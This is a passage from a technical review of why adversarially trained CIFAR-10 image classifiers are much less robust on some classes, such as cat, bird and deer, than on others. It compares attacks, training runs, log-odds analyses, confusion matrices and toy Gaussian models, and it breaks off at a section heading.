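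| Training | Source | Model | Worst class, AutoAttack | Excess under PGD, worst class | Excess under PGD, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Pethick and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 12.6 | 10.9 | 5.0 |
| PGD training | Zhi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| PGD training | Zhi and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 22.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| TRADES | Zhi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 24.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
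| TRADES | Li and Liu | ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| TRADES | Zhi and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 27.7 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| TRADES | Li and Liu | WideResNet-34-10 | 20.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| TRADES | Jin and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 23.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

In seven of the eight models, PGD overstates worst-class robust accuracy by 1 to 4 points. It overstates the average by only slightly less, so for these two recipes, using AutoAttack instead barely changes the gap between them. However, 4 points is a large share of a worst-class robust accuracy of 25%.

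The model of Pethick and colleagues is the exception. Its worst class falls from 23.5% under PGD to 12.6% under AutoAttack, and its second worst from 24.5% to 16.7%. The PGD test used 20 steps, compared with 100 for Zhi and colleagues and for Li and Liu, but Jin and colleagues also used 20 and found a much smaller drop. Average robust accuracy fell about twice as far as in the other papers. That suggests either an unusually weak PGD test or a model that PGD is poor at attacking, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

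These results do not include the best class, so they do not give the full gap under AutoAttack, but they help show whether TRADES protects the worst class better than PGD training. In the ResNet-18 models of Zhi and colleagues, TRADES leads on worst-class accuracy by 6.5 points under PGD, 5.7 under AutoAttack and 3.5 under a 30-step C&W attack. TRADES therefore keeps most of its lead under AutoAttack, the strongest test, unlike in the models of Tian and colleagues.

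### Checkpoints and random seeds

A training run produces a slightly different model after every epoch, and researchers have to choose which one to test. The choice matters because of robust overfitting. Zhi and colleagues describe how, after the learning rate drops, the loss on training images keeps falling while the loss on test images dips and then climbs steeply. Many researchers therefore keep the best checkpoint instead of the last one, so they have to define "best".

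Pethick and colleagues compared two answers for ordinary PGD training, using a held-out set of images to make the choice and 20-step PGD for the test:

| Checkpoint with the highest held-out robust accuracy | Average, test | Worst class, test |
|---|---|---|
| On average | 51.4 | 23.5 |
| On the worst class | 49.1 | 28.6 |

Selecting the checkpoint by worst-class accuracy raised that accuracy by 5.1 points and lowered the average by 2.3 points. The worst class gains about as much from replacing PGD training with TRADES.

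This selection used images separate from the test set, so the higher figure does not come from picking the best of many test results. Selecting on the test set would bias the figure upward. Pethick and colleagues did this in one comparison with larger published models, to match how those models had been chosen.

The same classes stay weak throughout training. Tian and colleagues plotted each class's robust accuracy by epoch and found recognisable gaps between classes over the whole run, reaching 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10. In Pethick and colleagues' curves, the hard classes are bird, cat, deer and dog. Which classes are hard is more stable than the robust accuracy of any one of them.

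Retraining from a different random start also changes worst-class accuracy. Over three runs of PGD training, Pethick and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 51.6% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Worst-class robust accuracy was 20.7% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about eight times as large. On clean images, worst-class accuracy varied by 5.1 points and average accuracy by 0.7. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the difference in variation between worst-class and average accuracy is too large to come from that alone.

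This makes it doubtful that training settings are the main reason the worst-class results of Zhi and colleagues differ from those of Jin and colleagues by 4 to 6 points. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points per run, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 3.6 points, so random starts could account for much of the disagreement. For TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10, the three AutoAttack results for the worst class range from 20.9% to 27.7%, while the averages are all between 51.2% and 52.5%.

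*DAFA* (2024), a paper on fairer adversarial training, reports accuracies averaged over the last five epochs of three training runs, 15 models in all, on the grounds that class-wise accuracy varies more than average accuracy. Models from neighbouring epochs of one run have similar weights, so the 15 models provide less information than 15 separate runs would. Averaging still reduces the epoch-to-epoch fluctuation that affects results from a single checkpoint.

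### What a gap figure must state

Two gaps are comparable only if they were measured with similar attacks. Tian and colleagues' PGD-trained model has a gap of 39.7 points under FGSM, and their TRADES model has a gap of 51.2 points under PGD. Comparing these two figures would suggest that TRADES widens the gap by 11.5 points, but when both models are attacked with PGD, the difference is 4.9 points. Attacks with the same name can also have different settings. Tian and colleagues run the C&W attack for up to 1,000 iterations for each of five settings of an internal constant, while Zhi and colleagues use 30 steps. A report therefore needs to give the loss, the number and size of the steps, and the perturbation budget. For any model with flat confidence scores, it should also include AutoAttack or an attack of similar strength.

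A report of the gap also needs to state how many images of each class the attack covered, which checkpoint the researchers tested, how they selected it and on which images. It should give the accuracy of the best and worst classes next to the average, with the spread over several training runs. The attack-free score of Shah and colleagues needs no attack settings, but it still depends on the checkpoint and the random start of training, because both change the model.

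## How much of the gap adversarial training adds to standard training

At the usual perturbation budget, a standard-trained CIFAR-10 model has zero robust accuracy in every class, so robust accuracy can't be used to compare the gap before and after adversarial training. By this measure, adversarial training adds the whole 48.4-point gap that Xu and colleagues measured between cars and cats, because it helps cars more than cats without making any class less robust.

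Researchers have therefore used the clean accuracy of the standard model as the baseline, but describe the result differently. Xu and colleagues write that the disparity does not exist in standard-trained models on clean images, and Shah and colleagues write that adversarial training creates it. Benz and colleagues and Tian and colleagues write that standard training already produces a smaller disparity. The second description fits the numbers better. The standard model of Xu and colleagues recognises 98.2% of clean cars and 88.7% of clean cats, a gap of 9.5 points. If all ten classes were equally easy, chance would produce a gap of only about 2.3 points at this level of accuracy.

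### Why a standard model shows no robust gap

A robust accuracy of 0% on every class means that the perturbation budget exceeds the distance to the decision boundary for practically every image. Some classes may still be more fragile than others, because the score is 0% whether those distances are tiny or small.

Nanda and colleagues avoid this floor by estimating the distances themselves. They used standard training for five common networks on five datasets, including CIFAR-10, and divided the images into 151 groups by class or, for photographs of faces, also by attributes such as race. They then tested whether each group's images lie closer to the boundary than the rest. They estimated the distances with two attacks that search for the nearest misclassified image, and the results matched in 708 of 755 combinations of network and group. Some groups were close to the boundary in every network,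 which suggests the data is the cause. Others were close only in some networks, which suggests the cause is the model. The classes of a standard model therefore differ in robustness, at distances far below 8/255.

Clean accuracy does not reliably reveal these differences. In a toy example from the same paper, two classifiers both label every point correctly. With the first, 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses are close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed. With the second, 30% of each are.

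The gap also appears under a weaker attack. Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-56 whose clean accuracy of 93.7% indicates standard training. Its average accuracy fell to 59.5% on their adversarial examples, and cat was already the most vulnerable class.

Near-zero accuracy can hide class differences on larger datasets too. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a standard ImageNet model has very high error and little variation between classes under 40-step PGD, and takes this as a sign of uniform vulnerability. A perturbation budget so large that the model fails on almost every image would produce the same result, even if some classes were much more fragile than others.

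### Two steps from the clean gap to the robust gap

The most widely separated pair of figures comes from Tian and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial examples and kept the other settings the same. The clean accuracies of the standard model have a gap of 10.8 points and a variance of 10.75 squared points. The robust accuracies of the adversarially trained model have a gap of 52.8 points and a variance of 284.43. The gap is therefore about five times as large and the variance about 26 times, though the text of the paper gives 28. (On ImageNet the same comparison gives gaps of 68 and 78 points.)

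This comparison changes two things at once, the training and the test. Xu and colleagues report a third set of accuracies, those of the adversarially trained model on clean images, which makes it possible to take the steps one at a time:

| Model and test images | Car | Cat | Gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, clean | 98.2 | 88.7 | 9.5 | 8 |
| PGD training, clean | 93.9 | 65.2 | 28.7 | 85 |
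| PGD training, attacked | 65.7 | 17.3 | 48.4 | 243 |

On clean images, adversarial training triples the gap and multiplies the variance by about 11. Because both models are tested on clean images, this comparison does not depend on the choice of attack. Attacking the adversarially trained model at test time adds another 19.7 points. Comparing the first row directly with the last, as Tian and colleagues do with their own models, attributes the whole increase to training, although about half of it appears only under attack.

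The four weak classes fall behind cars in different ways. The next table splits each class's gap with cars into the part already present in the standard model, the clean error that adversarial training adds, and the boundary error.

| Class | Points behind cars under attack | Already in standard model | Added clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 48.4 | 9.5 | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| Deer | 40.4 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 25.7 |
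| Bird | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 16.9 |
| Dog | 32.1 | 8.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 |

Standard training accounts for a fifth of the cats' deficit and a quarter of the dogs', but only a tenth of the deer's.

The proportions are less stable than the total. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a WideResNet-28, and the gap between cars and cats under attack was again about 48 points (47.9). This time, 8.1 points were already present in the standard model, adversarial training added 11.6 points of clean error, and boundary error contributed 28.2. The larger network correctly classified 75.4% of clean cat images, compared with 65.2% for the smaller one, but the attack reversed more of its correct predictions. Retraining the same network can shift its worst-class clean accuracy by several points, so a single run of each model cannot show whether network size caused the difference.

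### Does the gap widen only because accuracy falls?

Xu and colleagues raise an objection to their own finding. Adversarial training lowers average accuracy, and this alone may widen the differences between classes. Even a hard class has limited room to fall behind when the average is 94%, but at 45% classes can be far above or far below the average.

How much of the gap adversarial training adds depends on how one compares a difference between accuracies near 100% with a difference between much lower ones. The standard model's error rate on cats is 6.3 times its error rate on cars. For the adversarially trained model, the ratio is 5.7 on clean images and 2.4 under attack, so by this measure adversarial training makes the two classes more equal. By the ratio of accuracies, it makes them less equal. Accuracy on cars is 1.1 times accuracy on cats in the standard model, and 3.8 times in the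 adversarially trained model under attack.

Log-odds treat accuracy and error symmetrically. For a class with accuracy p, they are

ln( p / (1 − p) )

A class at 50% accuracy has log-odds of 0, one at 90% has 2.2 and one at 10% has −2.2. If a change in training divides every class's odds by the same number, all log-odds fall by the same amount and the differences between them stay fixed, but the gap in percentage points can grow a lot. Xu and colleagues did not run this test. The following figures are a new calculation from their published error rates.

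| Model and test images | Log-odds, car | Log-odds, cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, clean | 4.00 | 2.06 | 1.94 |
| PGD training, clean | 2.73 | 0.63 | 2.11 |
| PGD training, attacked | 0.65 | −1.56 | 2.21 |

The difference in log-odds between cars and cats grows by only 0.27 from the first row to the last, about one standard error, so the objection looks right for this pair of classes. The standard model's log-odds for cars are imprecise because it misclassifies only 18 of 1,000.

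The same calculation for all ten classes gives a more mixed result. The third column shows the robust accuracy each class would have if adversarial training and the attack together divided the odds of every class by 23, the number that brings the average down to the measured 44.7%.

| Class | Standard model, clean | Robust accuracy if all odds fell equally | Measured robust accuracy | Difference |
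|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2 | 70.4 | 65.7 | −4.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 54.6 | 59.2 | +4.6 |
| Airplane | 96.0 | 51.1 | 55.1 | +4.0 |
| Truck | 95.7 | 49.2 | 57.7 | +8.5 |
| Frog | 94.9 | 44.8 | 48.5 | +3.7 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 44.3 | 53.0 | +8.7 |
| Deer | 93.9 | 40.1 | 25.3 | −14.8 |
| Bird | 93.6 | 38.9 | 31.6 | −7.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | +5.4 |
| Cat | 88.7 | 25.5 | 17.3 | −8.2 |

An equal loss would produce a gap of 44.9 points, close to the measured 48.4, but a variance of only 152 squared points, compared with the measured 243. The gap matches so well partly because cars also do worse than expected, which offsets some of the cats' shortfall. Most of the differences in the last column are within about two standard errors, but the shortfalls for deer and cats exceed three standard errors.

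Deer are the clearest evidence that the loss of accuracy isn't uniform, because a uniform loss could not change the order of the classes. The standard model makes fewer mistakes on deer (6.1%) than on dogs (10.0%), but robust accuracy is 8.3 points lower on deer than on dogs. This is a shift of 0.94 in log-odds, nearly five standard errors. The gap between deer and frogs grows from 1 point in standard accuracy to 23 points in robust accuracy. Birds also fall below dogs, by 2 points. The order of the same pairs reverses with the WideResNet-28, which has robust accuracies of 38.4% on dogs, 34.2% on birds and 24.5% on deer.

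The near-constant difference between cars and cats also depends on the scale. Log-odds are the natural scale if the distances of a class's images from the boundary follow a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. With normal distributions of equal width, the distance between cars and cats grows by half, from 0.89 to 1.35 standard deviations, and an equal loss for all classes predicts a gap of 34 points instead of 45. Nobody knows which distribution is closer to the truth. Falling accuracy seems to account for roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the widening between the best and worst classes, and for much less of the change for deer.

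Even if a parallel shift in log-odds fully explained the gap, an attacker would still succeed on 83% of cats and 34% of cars, and a user who depends on the cat class would still have the same problem. The calculation is relevant to what causes the gap, and therefore to whether a more accurate model should be expected to have a smaller one.

### A model with two bell curves

Xu and colleagues answer the objection with a simplified problem in which average accuracy barely changes. Two equally common classes form bell-shaped clouds of points, and one cloud is more spread out, so the best straight boundary makes more errors on it. An attacker who can move every point by ε towards the other class in effect brings the clouds' centres closer together, which moves the best boundary towards the spread-out class. In their illustration the centres are at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the variances are 2 and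 1, and ε is 0.5. For these values, the best boundary without an attacker has calculated clean errors of 1.1% on the hard class and 0.8% on the easy one, and the best boundary with an attacker has clean errors of 1.5% and 0.5%. The average error rises by only 0.05 percentage points, but the gap grows from 0.4 to 1.0 points.

This shows that adversarial training can widen a clean gap without lowering average accuracy. It is less clear that this happens on CIFAR-10, where no class gains clean accuracy and even cars fall from 98.2% to 93.9%. Xu and colleagues therefore extend the model in an appendix by adding many weak features that help on clean data but that an attacker can reverse, so a robust classifier cannot use them. Both classes then lose accuracy, and the spread-out class loses more. But average accuracy also falls, so the version that is more like CIFAR-10 no longer separates the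 two explanations.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, criticise this analysis as too dependent on specific parameter choices. They allow arbitrary centres and several types of perturbation, but give the two clouds the same shape, so that neither class is inherently harder. If the classes are also equally common, the best robust classifier loses the same clean accuracy on both, so no gap appears. If one class is more common, robustness widens the accuracy gap in its favour. A fall in average accuracy therefore creates a disparity only if the classes already differ, whether in spread, as in Xu and colleagues' model, or in frequency.

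Their experiments, averaged over five runs, agree with this for synthetic data and MNIST handwritten digits, where adversarial training of a linear classifier on balanced classes added almost no disparity. It did add disparity for a small two-layer network trained on a balanced set of CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, which Hu and colleagues attribute to cats being much harder to learn than dogs. They measured only clean accuracy, so their results apply to the first step, from 9.5 to 28.7 points, and not to the boundary error that the attack adds.

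The shape of the data distributions matters in their theory too. With Cauchy distributions, in which extreme values are common, robustness can leave the disparity between a frequent and a rare class unchanged or even reduce it. A claim that adversarial training must widen gaps therefore depends on an assumption about the data, as does the log-odds comparison.

### Are some classes simply harder?

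Ahn's *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models* argues that the disparity arises primarily because adversarial training amplifies differences that already exist between classes. If so, the classes that are hard to learn from clean images should also be the least robust. Ahn trained a small ResNet-9 on CIFAR-100 with standard training, PGD training, TRADES and several variants, and followed the training accuracy of individual classes. Accuracy on chairs rose steadily under every method, while accuracy on foxes fluctuated throughout, including under standard training. Ahn concludes that stable learning on clean images predicts robustness.

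The evidence consists mostly of training curves for selected classes, so it illustrates the relationship better than it measures its strength. Results on CIFAR-10 give some idea of that strength. In Xu and colleagues' models, cars have the highest clean accuracy under standard training and cats the lowest, and the same is true of robust accuracy under adversarial training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) sorts the ten classes by how many easy and hard examples they contain. Its hard half consists of bird, cat, deer, dog and frog, which are also the five least robust classes in Xu and colleagues' table. Difficulty thus predicts fairly well which half a class falls into, but ranking by difficulty puts dogs and deer in the wrong order within the weak half.

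Ahn's results also suggest that the loss on CIFAR-100 is far from uniform across classes. The standard model's clean accuracy is 91% on its best class and 39% on its worst. With PGD training, the best-class accuracy falls only to 87%. An equal loss in log-odds would have lowered the worst-class accuracy to about 30%, but it is 1% for the PGD-trained model and 11% for the TRADES model. These figures are imprecise because each class has only 100 test images, though sampling error can hardly explain a fall to 1%. "Magnified" is therefore accurate for PGD training here, even after allowing for the lower average accuracy.

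### Comparisons at similar average accuracy

Comparing models with nearly the same average accuracy is the most direct way to separate the gap from the average. Ahn's TRADES model has a slightly lower average clean accuracy than the PGD-trained model (47.7% versus 49.6%), but its accuracy varies less across classes, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points versus 21.6.

Experiments with fairer training methods provide more such pairs. Xu and colleagues increased the training weight of classes whose errors were too far above the average:

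| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| With class weights | 84.0 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 26.7 |

The averages fall by about 1 point or less, while the worst class gains 11.3 points on clean images and 9.4 under attack. Benz and colleagues found something similar with a ResNet-56. The worst class of their adversarially trained model was about 30 points below the average clean accuracy of 78.9%. Class weights cut this gap to about 10 points and lowered the average to 75%. Their standard model had a 9-point gap and an average of 92.9%.

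More recently, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on soft labels, which assign a small probability to the wrong classes. They compared equally soft labels for all classes with sharper labels for the hard ones. The sharper labels raised robust accuracy on the two weakest classes, which had started at 24.2% and 30.9%, while the average rose only slightly. A MobileNet-v2 gave similar results. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* does not separate changes in the gap between classes from changes in average performance, because the training variant with less variation between classes on clean ImageNet images also had a lower average error.

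These pairs refute the strong form of the objection, that a lower average forces a larger gap. A lower average could still widen the gap when nobody intervenes. The pairs are not evidence of whether it does, or by how much, because researchers designed the fairer methods to shrink the gap.

Testing whether lower accuracy alone explains the gap requires a model that loses accuracy for a reason unrelated to adversarial training. Benz and colleagues come close by testing the standard ResNet-56 on images with natural corruptions. Reduced contrast lowered its average accuracy from 93.7% to 75.0%, and simulated frost lowered it to 74.2%, both below the clean accuracy of their adversarially trained model. The weakest class was dog for most corruptions but cat under adversarial perturbation. Gaussian noise lowered the average to 41.6%, yet accuracy on frogs was strikingly high because the model labelled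 many images of other classes as frogs. Which classes do worst therefore depends on what lowers the average. However, corrupting test images is an imperfect control for a change in training. A better control would be a standard model trained on so few images that its clean accuracy falls to 84%. If its gap between cars and cats were also near 29 points, lower accuracy alone would account for the disparity in clean accuracy.

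## Why cat, bird and deer fare worst

A confusion matrix shows which classes a model mistakes for which others. Each row is a true class, each column is a predicted class, and each cell counts the images of the row's class that the model assigned to the column's class. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal.

Tian and colleagues give the full row for the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set, apparently for their TRADES model. The attack is Temperature-PGD, the PGD variant that sharpens the model's scores.

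| Predicted class | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 |
| Automobile | 4 | 16 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 |

Of the 738 errors under attack, 641 (87%) are predictions of another animal. Animals make up five of the nine wrong classes, so the figure would be only 56% if errors were spread evenly. On clean images it is almost the same, at 86%. The attack multiplies the number of errors by 2.5, but the model predicts much the same wrong classes, in nearly the same order of frequency, so the attack mostly exploits confusions the model already has.

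*DAFA* reports the same bias towards similar classes and contrasts it with what happens when some classes have far more training images than others, where models tend to label images of rare classes as frequent ones. The cat row shows no comparable bias towards easy classes, since automobile, the most robust class, receives only 16 of the 738 errors.

The row records only the class the model predicted for each image after the attack. Some of the 254 images it classified as dogs may also have been close enough to another class, such as frog, for the attack to succeed even if there were no dog class.

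### Symmetry between classes

Tian and colleagues plotted confusion matrices for adversarially trained models on six datasets, and all were roughly symmetrical about the diagonal. This means that if a model often mistakes one class for another under attack, it usually makes the reverse mistake about as often. Benz and colleagues found the same symmetry on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56. This is likely because two classes share one boundary, so if many cats lie close to it because they look like dogs, many dogs probably lie close to it on the other side.

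In Tian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 confusion matrix, the most common confusions are among the six animals or among the four vehicles, and few images are mistaken for a class in the other group. Among the vehicles, the main confusions are between automobiles and trucks and between airplanes and ships. Benz and colleagues checked a finer grouping on CIFAR-100, which divides its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. Their model often confused one kind of person with another, but almost never a person with a reptile.

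Cats and dogs are mistaken for each other about equally often, so their resemblance can't by itself explain why cats are less robust than dogs. A class also has to be easily confused with several others to end up at the bottom. Cats are misclassified as each of four other classes more than 80 times. Automobiles have one obvious lookalike, trucks, and are still the most robust class. Being an animal isn't enough to put a class at the bottom either, since horses and frogs are much more robust than the other four animal classes.

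In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022), Sun, Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unfairness. Source-class unfairness means that attacks can push images out of some classes more easily than others. They measure it by running PGD in very small steps and counting the steps needed to change the predicted label. Target-class unfairness means that attacked images are misclassified into some classes more often than others. In their PGD-trained ResNet-18, images from the less robust classes needed fewer steps, and attacked images from other classes were more often misclassified into those classes.

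Sun and colleagues suspect that both kinds contribute to the gap, but neither is clearly a separate cause. In a symmetric confusion matrix, every class receives as many misclassified images as it loses, so the weak classes would be the most common targets anyway. The number of attack steps also nearly restates robust accuracy, since it adds up the share of images still classified correctly after each step. The distinction is more useful for describing the threat, because the cat class's weakness also helps an attacker who wants some other picture labelled "cat".

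### Training without some of the classes

If similar classes cause the errors, removing them from the training data should make some of the images robust. Tian and colleagues took 200 cat images that the model classified as dogs under attack, then retrained the model without any dog images. Of the 200 cat images, 119 became robust. The cat row above gives a count of 254 instead of 200, so the two results probably come from different models or attacks.

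The attack could have pushed every one of these cats into another class, but for 60% of them the dog boundary seems to have been the only one within reach. These 119 images amount to only 12 percentage points of robust accuracy on cats, so the dog class would account for about a quarter of the gap between cats and automobiles even if no other cat image became more vulnerable. The experiment also lacks a control. Retraining on all ten classes from a different random start would make some of the 200 images robust by chance, and nobody has reported how many.

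Sun and colleagues removed four classes at a time, using PGD training and a ResNet-18. The table gives their error rates as accuracies.

| Classes kept | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 86.6 | 68.5 | 47.1 | 18.8 |
| Without bird, cat, deer and dog | 94.9 | 93.6 | 64.3 | 50.7 |
| Without automobile, frog, ship and truck | 82.2 | 67.4 | 42.1 | 19.5 |

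Removing the weak classes raises worst-class robust accuracy by 32 points, but mostly because those classes are no longer counted. In the ten-class model of Xu and colleagues, frog was the weakest of the other six classes and already had a robust accuracy of 48.5%. The remaining classes do seem to benefit, judging by clean accuracy, which was 87.4% for frog in that model but is at least 93.6% for every class after the removal.

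Removing four strong classes barely changes the accuracy of the worst class, presumably cat. One of the four was frog, the second most common wrong label for cats in Tian and colleagues' test. Without the frog class, attacks could probably still get most of those cats misclassified as another animal. However, the comparison uses single training runs, and worst-class accuracy can vary by a few points between runs, so it does not rule out a small benefit.

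*DAFA* has the clearest evidence that a class's difficulty depends on the other classes in the training set. It compares two TRADES models, each trained on five classes. In the model trained on cats, birds, deer, dogs and horses, cats had the lowest robust accuracy. In the model trained on the same cat images and the four vehicle classes, cats had the highest. Any difficulty that comes from the cat images themselves, such as varied poses, was present in both training sets. It may still lower robust accuracy, but the comparison shows that changing the other classes can outweigh it.

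### Closeness and spread

*DAFA* uses nearly the same model of two bell-shaped clouds as Xu and colleagues but varies the distance between the clouds. Let m be half the distance between their centres along each of d features, and let the harder class have variance σ² and the easier one variance 1. The best robust classifier then has this robust error on the harder class:

Φ( −A·g + √( (A/σ)²·g² + 2 ln σ / (σ² − 1) ) ), with g = m − ε and A = 2√d·σ / (σ² − 1)

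Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the given value. The attack affects the formula only through g, where it shortens the distance by ε. This matters more when the distance is already small. The figures below are new calculations from the paper's formulas, using two features, variances of 2 and 1, and ε = 0.5.

| Half the distance between centres (m) | Gap without attack | Gap under attack |
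|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 17.8 points |
| 2 | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 0.01 points | 0.06 points |

The attack adds 12 points to the gap between the closest pair and almost nothing to the gap between the most distant pair. But closeness only magnifies the effect of a difference in variance. If both classes had the same variance, the gap would be zero at any distance. With three classes, a gap can arise even when the variances are equal. *DAFA* gives the example of three such classes in a row, where the middle one is the hardest because it has a neighbour on each side. Cats are closer to this case, because their images are misclassified as several other classes.

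The paper tests the two-class prediction by pairing birds with deer, horses and trucks in turn, in order of increasing distance from birds. As the distance grows, accuracy on birds rises and the gap between the two classes shrinks. The three partner classes are about equally easy to tell from one another, so how hard each one is to classify is unlikely to explain the trend.

Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, *DAFA* also finds that robust accuracy rises with a class's average distance from the others and has no visible relation to its variance. This is weaker evidence, because both distance and variance are computed from the trained network's internal features. A network that has failed to separate cats from dogs will place their features close together, so the short distance may be a result of the confusion as well as a cause. Training also changes how widely a class's features spread, so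 low feature variance does not mean that the images vary little. The result therefore doesn't refute Xu and colleagues' explanation, which concerns the spread of the data.

### Moving the boundary between cats and dogs

In their earlier experiment, Tian and colleagues kept all ten classes but lowered the TRADES weight for dogs, and this changed the accuracy on cats. The training images were the same, so the low accuracy on cats depends partly on where training places the boundary between cats and dogs, not only on the data.

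With the lower weight, both classes have a robust accuracy of about 34%, still far below the vehicles, and together they are no more robust than before. Resemblance may therefore limit the pair's combined robustness, while the training objective determines how that robustness is divided between them. The experiment does not explain why equal weights favour dogs.

### Backgrounds

Tian and colleagues also noticed that the cat images the model classified most confidently under attack had plain white backgrounds. When they replaced the background of all 1,000 cat test images with white, without retraining the model, robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Combining the white backgrounds with the lower weight for dogs raised robust accuracy on cats to 43.5%.

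Most of the gain came from a drop in the number of attacked images classified as dogs, from 254 to 136. Misclassifications as deer also fell, from 113 to 80. Misclassifications as airplanes rose from 34 to 76, which suggests that the model associates a plain, bright background with aircraft. Tian and colleagues conclude that clean predictions are not sensitive to the background, but although clean accuracy changed little, the distribution of errors among the wrong classes changed more. Clean cats labelled as deer fell from 38 to 13, and those labelled as airplanes rose from 18 to 39.

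So the background affects how robust a cat image is, but the experiment does not show that backgrounds cause the gap between classes. Only the cats received white backgrounds, and if dogs and cars gained as much from them, the gap would stay the same. White may also weaken the attack directly. White pixels already have the maximum colour value of 255, so an attack that produces valid images can only darken them, which halves its usual range.

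In a second experiment that also changed the training data, Tian and colleagues gave the handwritten digits of MNIST coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour. This barely affected standard training. After adversarial training, the model mistook attacked digits for others with the same background colour, but did so much less on clean images. For example, 2 and 3 shared a background and became easy to confuse, unlike 2 and 5, which had different backgrounds.

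This is good evidence that shared backgrounds can create a pattern of confusion. In CIFAR-10, classes are less closely tied to backgrounds, since cats appear on sofas as well as on grass. The evidence that backgrounds matter for birds is also weak. Sun and colleagues show an image their PGD-trained model misclassified, of a bird with spread wings against a blue sky, and point out that it resembles airplane photographs. They chose the example by hand, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common such errors are.

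### Features and natural corruptions

Benz and colleagues tested whether one kind of visual pattern causes the disparity. Earlier research had divided the patterns useful for classification into robust ones, which survive small perturbations, and non-robust ones, which an attacker can reverse. They built a dataset dominated by each kind and trained a ResNet-18 on each. Accuracy differed between classes in both cases, so non-robust patterns alone do not seem to be responsible.

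Natural corruptions change which class does worst. Benz and colleagues' standard-trained ResNet-56 usually did worst on dogs instead of cats, and with frost and pixelation, it did much worse on dogs than on any other class.

This fits the idea of a shared boundary. An attack can change each image in whatever way harms its classification most, so it can make the classifier mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats. A corruption such as blur changes all images in a similar way. If it makes animals look more like cats, dogs lose accuracy and cats may lose little. Gaussian noise had a similar one-sided effect that favoured frogs. The explanation for dogs is still a guess, but the confusion matrix for each corruption could test it. Similarity between classes seems to predict which classes are at risk better than it predicts which of them will do worst.

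### Are the images ambiguous to people?

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so a small brown animal in the distance may be hard for people to identify too. If changing each pixel by at most 8/255 makes a cat look like a dog to people, a model that labels it a dog is arguably not wrong.

People disagree about some of the unmodified images. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. They chose the dataset partly because its low resolution produces disagreement and partly because many of its images are close to the border between two categories. In examples from *Human-in-the-loop* (2023), two annotators labelled a frog as a horse or a deer, and annotators disagreed so much about one picture of a deer that their votes did not recover the right label.

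Adversarial perturbations can add to this ambiguity. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes an experiment in which people saw each image only briefly and made more errors when it was perturbed. When neither of the two available answers was correct, the perturbations also shifted people's choices towards the class the attack targeted, which a loss of image quality alone would not explain.

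*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, gives the most relevant estimate for CIFAR-10: the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so human accuracy would level off near 90%. They trained a model that reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, then asked people to label attacked images that had fooled it. One of their examples is a horse that people no longer recognised as one. For CIFAR-100, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an informal observation that successful attacks "not infrequently" changed what people saw too.

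The human study was small, and its 10% figure may be too high for the models discussed here. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily. Their own network was far more robust than the ResNet-18 models, whose average robust accuracy is below 50%, so attacking it probably required changes that people could see.

The estimate also covers all ten classes together, but ambiguity can affect the gap only if some classes are more ambiguous than others. In Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained model, the four weak classes had 53% of all errors under attack. If the ambiguous images followed the same distribution, they would make up about 13% of each weak class and 8% of each strong one. By this rough calculation, ambiguity would account for about 5 of the 29.5 points between the two groups. It could explain most of the difference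 only if nearly all the ambiguous images were birds, cats, deer or dogs, and the horse is one exception. Asking people to label attacked images of cats, deer and cars from the same model would measure how much ambiguity differs between those classes.

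## How the gap changes with the perturbation budget

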